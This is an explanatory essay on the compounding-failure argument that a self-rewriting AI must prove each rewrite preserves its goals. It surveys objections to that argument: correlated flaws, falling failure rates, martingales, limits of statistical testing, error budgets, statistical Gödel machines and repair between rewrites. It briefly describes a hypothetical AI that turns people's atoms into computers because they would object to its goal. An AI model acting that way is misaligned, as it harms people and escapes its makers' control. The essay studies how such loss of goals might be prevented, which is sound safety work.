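# Objections to the claim that an AI must prove each rewrite safe because small failure chances compound

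## The argument and the assumptions it rests on

The compounding-failure argument in AI safety concerns machines that redesign themselves. It relies on the arithmetic that a small chance of failure, taken often enough, makes at least one failure nearly certain. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein applied this to an AI that changes its own design a billion times or more. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), and Fallenstein was a researcher at Bristol University who had attended MIRI's workshops. They argued that such an AI will almost surely lose the goals its makers gave it unless the chance of losing them at each change is minute, and that something like formal mathematical proof is the way to make it minute. The arithmetic is sound, but replies to the argument deny one or another of the assumptions that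 connect it to real machines.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea of a self-improving machine to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then find and make further improvements, and soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this the intelligence explosion. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the machine that starts this process a "seed AI", meaning an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself, with full access to its own source code. An immature seed AI might only mutate bits of that code blindly, while a mature one could alter any byte of memory it can see.

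A rewrite, often called "self-modification", is one change that an AI makes to its own design, or one successor that it builds. Goal stability means that the system that results from a rewrite pursues the same goals as the system before it. This matters to the makers of a seed AI because the version they care about most is a late one, which is far more capable than anything they built themselves. Fallenstein gave an example in an August 2013 interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, of a machine whose only goal ends up being to calculate as many digits of π as it can. The machine is not hostile to people, but it could turn their atoms into more computers, and they are a threat to it because they are likely to object.

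There is some reason to think that none of this calls for special care, because an AI that starts with good goals will protect them. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, was answering people who thought safe AI impossible because any powerful AI could edit its own code and remove its makers' constraints. He replied that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Omohundro (2008) argued more generally that almost all self-improving systems will be inclined to protect their utility functions, the numerical statements of what they value, from modification.

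So the AI's motives favor stability, at least if it begins with the right ones. Yudkowsky then turns to its competence in his chapter: "But what if I try to modify myself, and make a mistake?" The compounding-failure argument is about this kind of mistake.

### The arithmetic

Let e be the per-rewrite failure chance: the probability that one rewrite corrupts the goals, given that all earlier ones went well. The goals come through one rewrite with probability 1 − e, through two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and through N rewrites with probability

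(1 − e)^N ≈ exp(−Ne)

where exp is the exponential function. The approximation is good when e is small, because the natural logarithm of 1 − e is then very nearly −e. For practical purposes the survival chance depends only on the product Ne, so a thousand rewrites at one chance in a thousand come out the same as a billion rewrites at one in a billion.

For a billion rewrites the figures are as follows.

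| Per-rewrite failure chance | Ne | Chance that the goals survive a billion rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 1,000 | about 5 × 10^−435 |
| one in 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| one in a billion | 1 | 37% |
| one in 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| one in 100 billion | 0.01 | 99% |

A failure chance of one in a million per rewrite leaves the AI no realistic chance of keeping its goals, even though that rate would be excellent in most human undertakings. The probability that the goals survive falls to a half after about 693,000 rewrites, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Reducing the failure chance from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore still leaves the AI almost certain to lose its goals. Almost all of the rise from near-certain loss to near-certain survival happens as the failure chance falls from one in 100 million to one in 100 billion.

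For a 99 percent chance of surviving N rewrites, the chance of failure per rewrite, e, has to be about 0.01 divided by N. For a billion rewrites, that is one in 100 billion. With the same e, the chance of surviving ten billion rewrites would be only about 90 percent.

The multiplication is valid even if failures are not statistically independent, because e is defined as the chance that a rewrite fails given that all earlier ones succeeded. If this chance differs from rewrite to rewrite, the probability of getting through all N without a failure is (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_N), which always holds. The substantive assumption is that these chances are all equal, or at least that they do not shrink with successive rewrites.

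### From a demand to a number

The demand for goals that outlast redesign goes back at least to 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky listed the assumptions a cautious designer should make, much as a bridge-builder plans for ten times the expected traffic. The designer should assume that the AI will quickly change its own architecture, so human input can't be counted on during the changes. The designer should also assume that Friendliness (his term for goals that benefit people) must survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, architecture and philosophy, and that the first version to pass beyond human level must contain "zero nonrecoverable errors".

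The word "nonrecoverable" matters a great deal there. Yudkowsky's 2001 text assumes that programmers will make mistakes, and it calls for goals sturdy enough to survive bits flipped by radiation and changes that have spread only halfway through the code. He expected a mature AI to correct accidental flaws in its own goal system, provided that it had a core that wanted to. A 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: supergoal stability*, similarly warned that anyone who pictures a self-improving mind as drifting at random has overlooked the forces that keep its course from being mere drift. On repair, these early writings are closer to the views of some later critics of the compounding-failure argument than to the argument itself.

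Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts probabilistic self-modification that keeps no fixed target, such as directed evolution, with deductive self-improvement, which has about a 100 percent chance of keeping some property of the system unchanged. The essay lists both as ways to wipe out the human species. It includes the deductive kind because programmers might perfectly preserve a property that does not do what they think it does.

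In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky used computer chips to introduce formal proof. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it ships, so engineers formally prove that the design is correct. A formal proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by fixed rules from the axioms (the starting assumptions) or from earlier steps. A simple program can check such a chain, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. No human could reliably check that many steps, and the theorem-proving programs of the day could not find a proof that long without human guidance. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI could perhaps combine a program's reliability in checking proofs with a human's ability to guide the search for them, and apply both to its own code. He called this "one way" for the AI to remain "knowably stable in its goals" over a large number of rewrites,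 without claiming that it was the only way.

The 2013 statements of the argument centre on the number of self-modifications. Early that year Yudkowsky joined an online discussion of whether the Singularity Institute's plan was feasible. Some participants favoured a collection of imperfect heuristic safety measures over a formal theory. He answered that any chance of goal corruption that arises independently at each self-modification will add up to near certainty over a billion modifications. But he said that self-modification begins inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable, so mathematically crisp methods might keep such a chance from arising. He thought that designers who gave a heuristic scheme a 40 percent chance of working actually faced a chance of doom close to 100 percent, not 60, and would never notice because they had not worked through the problem in enough detail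 to see it. The word "any" is too strong, since a chance of one in 100 billion per modification adds up to only about one percent over a billion modifications. The argument holds for failure chances down to roughly one in a billion, which is still lower than most people can claim for most things.

Yudkowsky gave a more careful version in June, in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft paper on his research with Marcello Herreshoff. The paper was about "tiling" agents, whose decision rules approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. He wrote that proof was of interest because the total risk of catastrophe should not have a "significant conditionally independent component" at each self-modification. Here, a conditionally independent failure is one that has a new chance of occurring at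 each rewrite, whatever happened at the earlier ones. He added that proofs are as strong as their axioms, and that if the axioms are true, proofs bring no significant new risk at each step.

He therefore concluded that statistical testing, which scores candidate designs on a set of problems and averages the results, does not suit rewrites that could cause catastrophe, for instance by altering how the AI represents or interprets its goals. A rough calculation supports him. Testers relying on trials alone would need about 300 billion without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100 billion.

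Fallenstein gave a different reason for distrusting tests when Luke Muehlhauser interviewed her for MIRI in August. An AI considering a rewrite early on needs to know whether the change will still work as intended much later, when the AI is far more intelligent than people and operates across the solar system and beyond. Testing this would require the resources of the later AI, so the early AI has to reason abstractly about situations unlike any it can simulate, and reach extreme confidence in its conclusions. She said there is "exactly one way we know" to do that, which is formally verified proof. This claim is much stronger than what Yudkowsky had written in 2006. She also said that a failure chance of one in 100 billion per rewrite would be sufficient for a 99 percent chance of success. A chance that low was not strictly necessary, she said, because martingales, a tool from probability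 theory that Jacob Steinhardt had recommended, would permit slightly larger risks under some circumstances.

### What its proponents did not claim

Both proponents said they were not demanding perfect safety. In his June post, Yudkowsky dismissed "absolute safety-feeling" as a chimera, and he had already granted in the earlier discussion that the approach he favoured was not 100 percent safe. He objected only to risk that arises anew at each rewrite. If there is a 10 percent chance that the whole design rests on a false axiom, and no fresh risk at any rewrite, the AI has a 90 percent chance of keeping its goals through a billion rewrites, because the flaw is either there from the beginning or not there at all. If each rewrite also carries a fresh one-in-a-million risk, that chance falls to almost zero.

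In June he also hedged his conclusion, saying that something like mathematical reasoning "may be appropriate" for certain types of self-modification during some stages of development. In the earlier discussion, he had based his case for strict methods partly on not yet having thought of a way to do without them, so it remains possible that someone else could think of one.

Fallenstein expected a realistic AI to prove theorems about how its own components would behave on an ideal computer. It would then use probabilistic reasoning and error correction to make it extremely likely that a physical computer, which a cosmic ray may strike at any time, behaves the same way. For image processing, where the AI can recover from a mistake, it might well rely on experience of what tends to work, but she thought it unlikely to do so for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.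 She did not expect it to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes, because any practical AI will be uncertain about many things and will have to reason with probabilities. In MIRI's interview, the agent that acts only on such proofs was a toy model, useful for exposing the Löbian obstacle, which concerns whether a system that relies on proofs can approve a successor that relies on the same proofs.

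Nobody presented the tiling formalism as a blueprint for a real AI. Yudkowsky said the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work and compared it to a description of perfect chess with infinite computing power. Such a description is far from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, but someone who cannot give even that much is confused about chess. One commenter under the *Tiling Agents* post was unconvinced and asked why this model should be more relevant to safe AI than a model of self-improvement based on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that tunes its own scoring rules. The answer in the thread was that a field has to start somewhere, and that a definite formalism at least lets people state what it fails to do. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but it does little to show that real AIs will face the problem in the form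 the programme gives it.

### The premises

The argument has two conclusions: that the chance of failure at each rewrite must be minute, and that proof is the way to make it so. One can accept the first without accepting the second. Together they rest on six premises, some explicit in the 2013 statements and others implicit.

1. The failure chance arises afresh at each rewrite and does not become smaller as the rewrites go by. This is what permits a single e in the formula. The reply that failures are neither independent nor constant denies it.

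2. A failure is irrecoverable: no later version of the AI, and no overseer, will undo the loss of the goals. The formula counts an AI as lost at its first failure and has no term for getting the goals back. The reply that errors are open to repair between rewrites denies this.

3. The rewrites are very many. Yudkowsky spoke of a billion and Fallenstein of billions, in both cases without deriving the figure, and the required e shrinks in direct proportion to it. The reply that there will be few rewrites denies this premise, and much depends on what counts as one rewrite.

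4. No ordinary judgement gives enough confidence. Testing, experience and careful informal thought all fall short of one in 100 billion, or cannot be known to reach it. The reply that humans keep their values without proof denies this.

5. The AI must verify the goals in advance, because nothing outside it will hold them in place afterwards. The 2013 statements leave this mostly unspoken. It is plainer in the 2001 table, with its warning not to count on human input during changes. The reply that continuing feedback can hold goals in place denies it.

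6. Proof does supply the confidence. For this the axioms have to be true, and the specification, the formal statement of what the proof is supposed to guarantee, has to capture the goals that the makers had in mind. The reply that proof has gaps of its own denies this.

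## Whether failures are independent and equally likely at every rewrite

The formula (1 − e)^N applies the same failure chance to every rewrite. Nobody has measured such a chance, and real ones would surely differ between designs and between stages of an AI's development. If the chances are unequal, even a billion of them can add up to a small total. In online discussions in 2013, one commenter raised the possibility of flaws common to all the rewrites. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, pointed to failure chances that shrink over successive rewrites. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, proposed martingales, which can keep the total risk bounded however long a process runs.

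### Flaws that all the rewrites share

Suppose that 1 percent of AI designs carry a flaw in the code that approves rewrites, and that this flaw corrupts the goals at one rewrite in a thousand. The other 99 percent carry no flaw at all. Someone who doesn't know which sort of design they have should put the chance of failure at the first rewrite at 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. If the AI faced that chance afresh at each of a million rewrites, its goals would survive with probability exp(−10), about 0.005 percent. The true probability is

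0.99 + 0.01 × 0.999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99

because the flawed designs almost all fail and the sound ones never do. Both calculations start from the same first-rewrite chance, yet their answers differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

The gap arises because e, in this example, falls as clean rewrites accumulate, since each one is slight evidence that the design is sound. By Bayes' theorem, 1,000 clean rewrites lower the probability of the flaw from 1 percent to 0.37 percent, and 10,000 lower it to about one in 2 million. The chance of failure at the next rewrite is then about one in 2 billion, even though nobody has improved the AI.

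The commenter made this point without the numbers, but added that ten clean rewrites make a large flaw less likely while being weak evidence against a flaw that rarely shows up. Ten such rewrites divide the odds of a flaw by 1,024 if it would show up in half of all rewrites, but reduce them by only about 1 percent if it would show up once in a thousand.

Over a billion rewrites, the dangerous flaws are the rare ones, because early rewrites are unlikely to reveal them. Suppose half of all designs carry a flaw that makes an AI lose its goals, on average, once in a billion rewrites. A million clean rewrites would lower the probability that an AI has the flaw only from 50 percent to 49.975 percent. Yet an AI with the flaw has a 63 percent chance of losing its goals before the billionth rewrite.

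The first example reflects the fact that the survival probability (1 − e)^N is a convex function of e, so averaging it over many possible designs gives at least as high a figure as applying it to the average e. Uncertainty about the design therefore never lowers the chance of survival, compared with an independent risk of the same average size at each rewrite. But survival can still be very unlikely. Someone with no idea of e might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the next rewrite fails after n clean ones is then 1/(n + 2), and the chance of surviving all N rewrites is 1/(N + 1), or about one in a billion for a billion rewrites. Even after a million clean rewrites, the AI would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the billionth with its goals intact.

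The 99 percent in the first example comes entirely from the assumption that 99 percent of designs have a failure chance of zero, and a designer would need a reason to believe that. Yudkowsky already allowed for shared causes, since he objected only to fresh risk. The commenter's reply refutes any calculation that takes the failure chance of the first rewrite and multiplies it out over the later ones, but it does not show that the fresh part of the risk is small.

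### Failure chances that fall

Sinick noted that if the chances of failure at successive stages are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total chance of failure is below 2 percent. These chances sum to about 1.1 percent. The total risk can therefore stay small even if every stage carries some risk, as long as the risks shrink fast enough.

The failure chances e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, each below 1, shrink fast enough to leave a nonzero probability of never failing if and only if their sum is finite. If the sum is infinite, that probability is zero, because 1 − e is never more than exp(−e), so the probability of never failing is at most exp(−sum). The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the chances, so a sum of 1 percent guarantees at least a 99 percent chance of never failing, even if the failures are not independent.

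Even a slow decline in the chance of failure greatly improves the odds of surviving a finite number of rewrites. If the chance of failure at the nth rewrite is 0.01/n, the sum of these chances grows without limit, and the AI will fail eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the AI's goals have about an 81 percent chance of surviving a billion rewrites.

However, Sinick's series relaxes the demand only for the first few rewrites. Its tenth term is already one in 100 billion, the figure Fallenstein gave as sufficient for every rewrite, and its twentieth is 10 billion times smaller. Any schedule of risks that adds up to 1 percent over a billion rewrites averages one in 100 billion per rewrite. A designer can take more of the risk early, when there may be no alternative, but the great majority of rewrites must still be about as safe as Fallenstein's figure requires.

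One participant asked in reply how the chances of failure would drop off if they were statistically independent. The participant wrote that this could happen in principle if humanity or lesser AIs solved many problems for the self-modifying AI over a long period, but thought neither that much outside help nor that much time seemed plausible. The participant also found it absurd to suppose that anyone could know enough about either to assign such probabilities.

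Sinick replied with the example of the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and is now much closer to growing continually. He expected this "goal" of growth to become steadily more stable, and thought AI might be similar. The analogy is weak evidence for failure rates as low as the argument needs. Thirty unbroken years of growth would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly chance of a downturn is below about 10 percent. An economy can also shrink for a year and recover, so its record is better evidence of whether a system repairs its failures than of how rarely they happen.

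The commenter who raised shared flaws suggested a more direct mechanism, in which an AI that grows more capable uses its expanding computing power to make each rewrite more secure than the last. The commenter pointed out that this strategy would have to come from somewhere, and that a designer could just as easily build an AI that accepts a one-in-10-billion chance of failure at every rewrite to save computation. The commenter considered that rate fatal, but such an AI would keep its goals through a billion rewrites with 90 percent probability. Over 100 billion rewrites, the probability falls to about 0.005 percent. Growing ability makes falling failure rates possible, but whether an AI uses its ability that way depends on its design, which its makers have to settle before the process starts.

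### Steinhardt's martingale proposal

Steinhardt said the first tool he would use is a martingale, a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given the whole history so far, equals the present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. In a submartingale the expected next value is at least the present one, and in a supermartingale it is at most the present one. He argued that if a step away from failure balances every step towards it, the failures become correlated, and the total risk can stay bounded over extremely long periods even though every step is uncertain.

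Another participant asked which random quantity he had in mind, and Fallenstein supplied one. She imagined a civilisation that controls a share X of the universe's resources, somewhere between 0 and 1, and that can never recover once X reaches 0. For an AI, X would be some score for the quality of its design, with catastrophe at 0. Suppose the score never falls in expectation. Then if X₀ is the score at the start and X_t the score at a later time t,

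X₀ ≤ E[X_t] ≤ P(X_t > 0)

where E is the expected value and P the probability. The first inequality is the assumption. The second holds because X_t is 0 if the catastrophe has happened and at most 1 if it hasn't, so its average can't exceed the probability that it hasn't. Because a score of 0 is permanent, the bound holds for all time. An AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99 percent chance of never failing, whether it makes ten rewrites or ten trillion.

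Fallenstein called this process a supermartingale. Steinhardt corrected the name to submartingale, the term for a quantity that may rise but not fall in expectation. The process becomes a supermartingale if 1 stands for failure and 0 for success. A score that starts at 0.01 and never rises in expectation then has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 1, which is the same bound stated in terms of failure.

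The condition also limits the risk at any single rewrite. If the score is x and the next rewrite fails with probability p, the expected score afterwards is at most 1 − p, so p can be no more than 1 − x. An AI with a score of 0.99 could take a 1 percent risk in one rewrite, but only if success raised its score to 1, where the condition allows no further risk. If it instead took a one-in-a-million risk at each rewrite, its score would have to rise slightly after each success to compensate. It would reach 1 after about 10,000 rewrites, and the rest of the billion would have to be perfectly safe.

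Fallenstein doubted that any of this helped. To her it sounded mostly like a restatement of the original wish, to have no independent chance of failure at each step and a good chance of never failing at all, without an explanation of how to achieve it. A short argument makes her objection exact. For any AI, let X be the probability, given everything known so far, that it will never lose its goals. X is automatically a martingale, because a coherent reasoner cannot expect their own probability to move in a predictable direction. The martingale condition is therefore equivalent to the result the designers want, since an AI has a 99 percent chance of keeping its goals forever if and only if some score of the required kind starts at 0.99 or higher.

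Steinhardt granted that martingales might in some sense be a rephrasing, but thought the rephrasing important because it suggests ways to proceed. An AI might accept a risk only when it expected to learn enough to offset that risk by lowering later ones. Designers could define a single quantity that combines the danger to humanity with the AI's uncertainty about the world and human wishes, and let the AI act only in ways that don't raise this quantity in expectation. The designers would need reason to think that the probabilities behind the expectation were well calibrated.

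Control engineering offers a good precedent for this. Engineers prove that a system is stable by finding a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that never increases as the system moves. The existence of such a function is often equivalent to stability, but the method is still useful because engineers can frequently write the function down and check it. Nobody in the 2013 exchange had a candidate function for AI goals. Without one, the guarantee depends on the calibration that Steinhardt asked for, and an AI that overrates its own score at the start will appear to satisfy the condition while its real risk is much higher.

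Yudkowsky wrote that he could imagine logical proofs about how a successor's algorithms would pursue a utility function, but he could not tell from the word "martingale" how to approach the problem or where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. He argued that testing could provide them only if the trials were independent draws from one fixed distribution, because otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt answered that not all statistical tests require that assumption.

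In her interview with MIRI later that year, Fallenstein gave the proposal somewhat more credit for allowing slightly larger risks, but said the AI would still need extremely high confidence on most of its rewrites. The arithmetic supports this. If the total risk over a billion rewrites is 1 percent, no more than about a tenth of them can carry a chance of failure above one in 10 billion.

### What testing can certify

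Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what a statistical test can show. A little testing can make us extremely confident that one design does better than another on average, but showing that a design hardly ever fails disastrously takes a great deal more.

Suppose testers run two designs on the same problems, score each result between 0 and 1, and want to estimate the average difference to within 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent samples, requires about 2 × ln(2/δ) / 0.01² paired trials, where δ is the chance of error they will accept. That is about 74,000 trials for a 5 percent chance of error and about 4.6 million for a chance of 10^−100. The second number is only about 63 times the first because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

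In another 2013 exchange, one participant asked what testing method could output a failure probability of 10^−100 for a general problem without trying 10^100 examples. Another replied that one can bound the difference between two means with that much confidence using far fewer samples. Both were right, but the question was about the rate of a rare event and the reply was about an average.

To detect a rare failure, testers have to run enough trials to have a fair chance of seeing it. If a design fails with probability p, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A failure rate of one in 100 billion therefore requires the 300 billion clean trials mentioned earlier. Comparing average scores does not avoid this requirement. A disaster that occurs once in 100 billion trials and loses the full point lowers the average by one hundred-billionth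 of a point, which is a billionth of the 0.01 margin in the example above.

The participant who defended testing also replied that neither proof nor statistics can handle a problem with no structure, and that a problem with enough structure to support proofs probably has some that testers can use. For example, suppose an AI has a backup check, so that it loses its goals only if two checks fail at the same rewrite, and the failures are independent. With about 3 million trials of each check without a failure, testers could show that each fails less than once in a million times. Both would then fail together less than once in a trillion times, a rate that would take 3 trillion trials without a failure to support directly.

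The low joint failure rate depends on the two checks failing independently. If one in a thousand of the first check's failures comes from a cause that also disables the second, the joint rate can be as high as one in a billion, a thousand times higher than if the checks were independent. Shared causes therefore raise the risk when they link the safeguards at a single rewrite, although they lower it when they link failures at different rewrites. The opposing participant was ready to accept a tiny failure chance from any statistical technique whose assumptions were true, but expected the main difficulty to be whether they were true.

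Yudkowsky's remark about context applies here, because the 300 billion trials count only if they come from the same distribution as the situations the AI will meet. Suppose that one situation in a billion is of a kind the testers never sampled, and that the AI fails in a tenth of those. Its overall failure chance is then at least one in 10 billion, ten times what the tests appeared to rule out. Steinhardt was correct that some tests don't need independent, identically distributed data. Tests built on martingales, for example, allow each trial to depend on earlier ones. But their results still describe the conditions that produced the data, so an AI that has moved beyond those conditions needs some other reason to trust them.

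### Spreading one error budget over all rewrites

An error budget is a fixed total failure probability that a designer divides among all future rewrites. It puts Sinick's falling series into the hands of whoever approves the changes, who can decide in advance how small each share will be. One convenient method is to make the shares proportional to 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so with a total budget of 1 percent the share of the nth rewrite is

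0.01 × 6 / (π²n²) ≈ 0.0061 / n²

and the total never exceeds 1 percent, even over infinitely many rewrites. The table compares two things that a tester might do with these shares. One is to certify that a new version beats the old one by an average of at least some fixed margin's worth of evidence, here 0.01 on the paired scale used above, with the share as the permitted chance of error. The other is to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the new version's rate of disaster is below the share.

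| Rewrite | Share of the budget | Paired trials for the average | Clean trials for the disaster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.6% | 102,000 | 490 |
| 1,000th | 6 × 10^−9 | 378,000 | 490 million |
| millionth | 6 × 10^−15 | 655,000 | 490 trillion |
| billionth | 6 × 10^−21 | 931,000 | 4.9 × 10^20 |

The number of trials needed to test average performance grows only about ninefold between the first rewrite and the billionth, again because of the logarithm. This partly answers the compounding-failure argument. Over any number of rewrites, a tester can have less than a 1 percent chance of ever approving a change that is worse on average, without any formal proof about the AI's code. But the number of trials needed to test the disaster rate grows by a factor of a billion billion over the same range.

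A rewrite can pass an accurate test of average performance and still carry the kind of risk that the argument is about. Suppose a change improves the average score by 0.02 but also has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The change will probably pass, and the average will really have improved. After a billion such changes, the goals would almost certainly be corrupted.

### The statistical Gödel machine

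Researchers have since built systems on this plan, starting from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that rewrites its own code only after it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. The machine therefore ignores any improvement it cannot prove useful. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber responds to the worry that later changes might be destructive by arguing that the proof for one rewrite already covers its effect on all the later rewrites that depend on it.

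Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, called such proofs unattainable in realistic machine learning, where outcomes are noisy and depend on huge numbers of settings. Their "statistical Gödel machine" replaces the proof with a test. It runs the old and new versions side by side and accepts a change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. One error budget covers the whole sequence of decisions.

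The gate's default test works like a bet and uses the tool Steinhardt had recommended. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each paired comparison that the new version will do better. If the new version is no better, the stake cannot grow in expectation. The stake is then a supermartingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, which is the inverted form of Fallenstein's bound. The gate accepts the change when the stake reaches 1/δ, and the guarantee holds no matter when the tester stops.

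The 2025 algorithm has a gap because it carries the stake over from one proposal to the next. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a good change has brought the stake to 50. A harmful change that halves the stake leaves it at 25, which is still above the threshold, so the gate admits it. The bound therefore holds only if no proposal in the sequence is a real improvement. A 2026 revision of the paper fixes this by resetting the stake to 1 for each test and giving the kth test a share of the budget equal to 0.05 divided by k(k + 1).

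The revision also withdraws some of the original evidence. In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported that the gate had certified a gain of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a standard image set for training classifiers. The revised paper gives 1.5 points for properly matched pairs and attributes the larger figure to a different baseline. It no longer counts a reported success on the simpler CIFAR-10 set because the displayed bounds do not support it.

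In one of the new experiments, a program repeatedly adjusted how finely it divided up an interval when calculating integrals. When it adopted any change that looked good in a quick trial, 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs took on at least one harmful change. With the gate, no run did, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain test at the 5 percent level, with no overall error budget, also prevented every harmful change and needed fewer comparisons than the gate. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a proper confirmation test, but it doesn't show that the budget adds any protection.

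In a simulation with 40 rounds per run, the shrinking budget cut the share of runs with at least one mistaken approval from 3.4–4.0 percent to 0.15–0.20 percent. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were approvals of changes that had no effect either way. The gate also approved fewer useful changes. At a fixed 5 percent error level, the confirmation test had a 29 percent chance of approving a modest real improvement, but under the shrinking budget that chance was below 5 percent by the tenth test. With a limit of 512 observations, no test at the tenth test's error level could have raised it above about 15 percent.

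These losses follow from the same logarithm that makes error budgets seem to require little extra evidence. A tester who wants to keep finding improvements of a given size has to collect more evidence each time. Wu and colleagues prove that the gate will approve only finitely many changes if the shares have a finite sum and the evidence available to each test stays within a fixed bound, in a sense they define. They also warn that for 512 observations the resulting limit is far too large to predict when approvals would stop. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, which covers agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. They conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit the performance that reliable self-improvement can reach.

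The revised paper states that the formal result "does not bound catastrophic tail losses", the kind of failure that concerned Yudkowsky. The budget also cannot correct a badly chosen objective or an evaluator that has changed.

### When the rewrites change what the tests mean

Yudkowsky's objection about changes of context is especially strong for an AI that changes itself, because its rewrites can cause those changes, whereas in most testing the world changes for reasons unrelated to the test. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that such an agent produces the data, the evaluator and the set of possible behaviours from which its next version will come, and so violates the assumption behind most guarantees in learning theory. The revised paper on the statistical Gödel machine likewise requires a new sampling argument whenever the distribution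 changes, and notes that dividing time into periods with separate budgets doesn't provide one.

Testing can also become less reliable as the rewrites go by, so the chance of failure might rise. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, first called *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when an agent that alters its own learning process can still learn from a limited number of examples. Their answer depends on capacity, or how many different patterns a family of models can fit. One measure of capacity is the largest number of data points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. A family with a capacity of 1,000 can fit any labels on some set of 1,000 points, so a model's perfect fit to those points is no evidence that it will label the next one correctly.

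One example is an agent that classifies points on a line with polynomials. Whenever a polynomial of higher degree scores better on the evidence it has, the agent raises its maximum degree by one. Each step looks like an improvement, but if nothing limits the degree, the agent's capacity grows until good scores no longer indicate that it will classify new points well. The general theorem is that an agent keeps its guarantee of learning, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if all the models its own rules could lead it to adopt have a common limit on their capacity. The agent in this framework makes a change only when it can formally prove that the change raises its immediate utility. That proof doesn't protect it here, because it establishes only a gain on finite evidence.

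Their remedy is to accept a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. With high probability, the true error then falls with each accepted change. But the theorem is about prediction error, and a system can predict well whatever its goal. It also assumes that all the data are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, the condition Yudkowsky doubted a self-improving AI would meet.

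The later position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests. It argues that a test of behaviour certifies the system as it acts now, while long-run safety depends on the learning process that will produce its later versions. A rewrite can alter that process while leaving present behaviour almost unchanged. The test may therefore approve the rewrite that does the damage, with the failure appearing many rewrites later. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

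Current systems with statistical guarantees deal with the problem by preventing the AI from changing most of itself. Sengupta's agent freezes its underlying language model and alters only a small add-on that steers the model and the surrounding software, all under one fixed error budget. On 52 programming tasks, the full set of methods solved four more tasks with one strong model and five more with another, though the choice of underlying model made the largest difference. Limiting what the AI can change makes it far more plausible that earlier tests still apply, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI could have rewritten the evaluator too.

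## Finding and repairing errors between rewrites

The formula (1 − e)^N counts an AI as lost at its first failure. One participant objected to this in the 2013 discussion where Yudkowsky spoke of a billion modifications. The participant wrote that if the first designers leave a problem unsolved, the fourth or the tenth generation of the design may still solve it, so we can't assume that a bug will last through a billion versions unnoticed and unfixed. The participant accepted that a self-improving system might get worse, but denied that compounding makes failure nearly certain, because a half-finished agent might muddle through and fix itself as it learned more about its intended purpose.

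This objection denies the premise that failures are irrecoverable. Its strength depends on how often repair fails, and a small extension of the formula can include that rate.

### The arithmetic of repair

Suppose that an AI's goals are always in one of three states: intact, damaged or lost. Damaged goals contain a fault that a later version or an overseer could still correct, and lost goals contain one that nobody ever will. At each rewrite, intact goals become damaged with probability d. At each rewrite after that, damaged goals become intact again with probability r, become lost with probability l, and otherwise stay damaged. Every episode of damage eventually ends in repair or in loss, and the share that ends in loss is l/(r + l). If damage is rare and brief, the chance of loss per rewrite is therefore about

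d × l/(r + l)

and this takes the place of e in the original formula.

If d, the chance that a rewrite damages the AI's goals, is one in a million, an AI that makes a billion rewrites suffers damage about 1,000 times. Without repair, its goals would almost certainly not survive. If repair succeeds in 99.9 percent of cases, it fails about once in those 1,000. The chance of losing the goals is then one in a billion per rewrite, and they survive all billion rewrites with probability exp(−1), or about 37 percent.

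If a second check, independent of the first, caught 99.9 percent of the faults the first one misses, the loss rate would fall to one in a trillion per rewrite, and the total risk over a billion rewrites would fall to about 0.1 percent. Each component is far less reliable than the whole scheme, so testers could establish its failure rate with a feasible number of trials.

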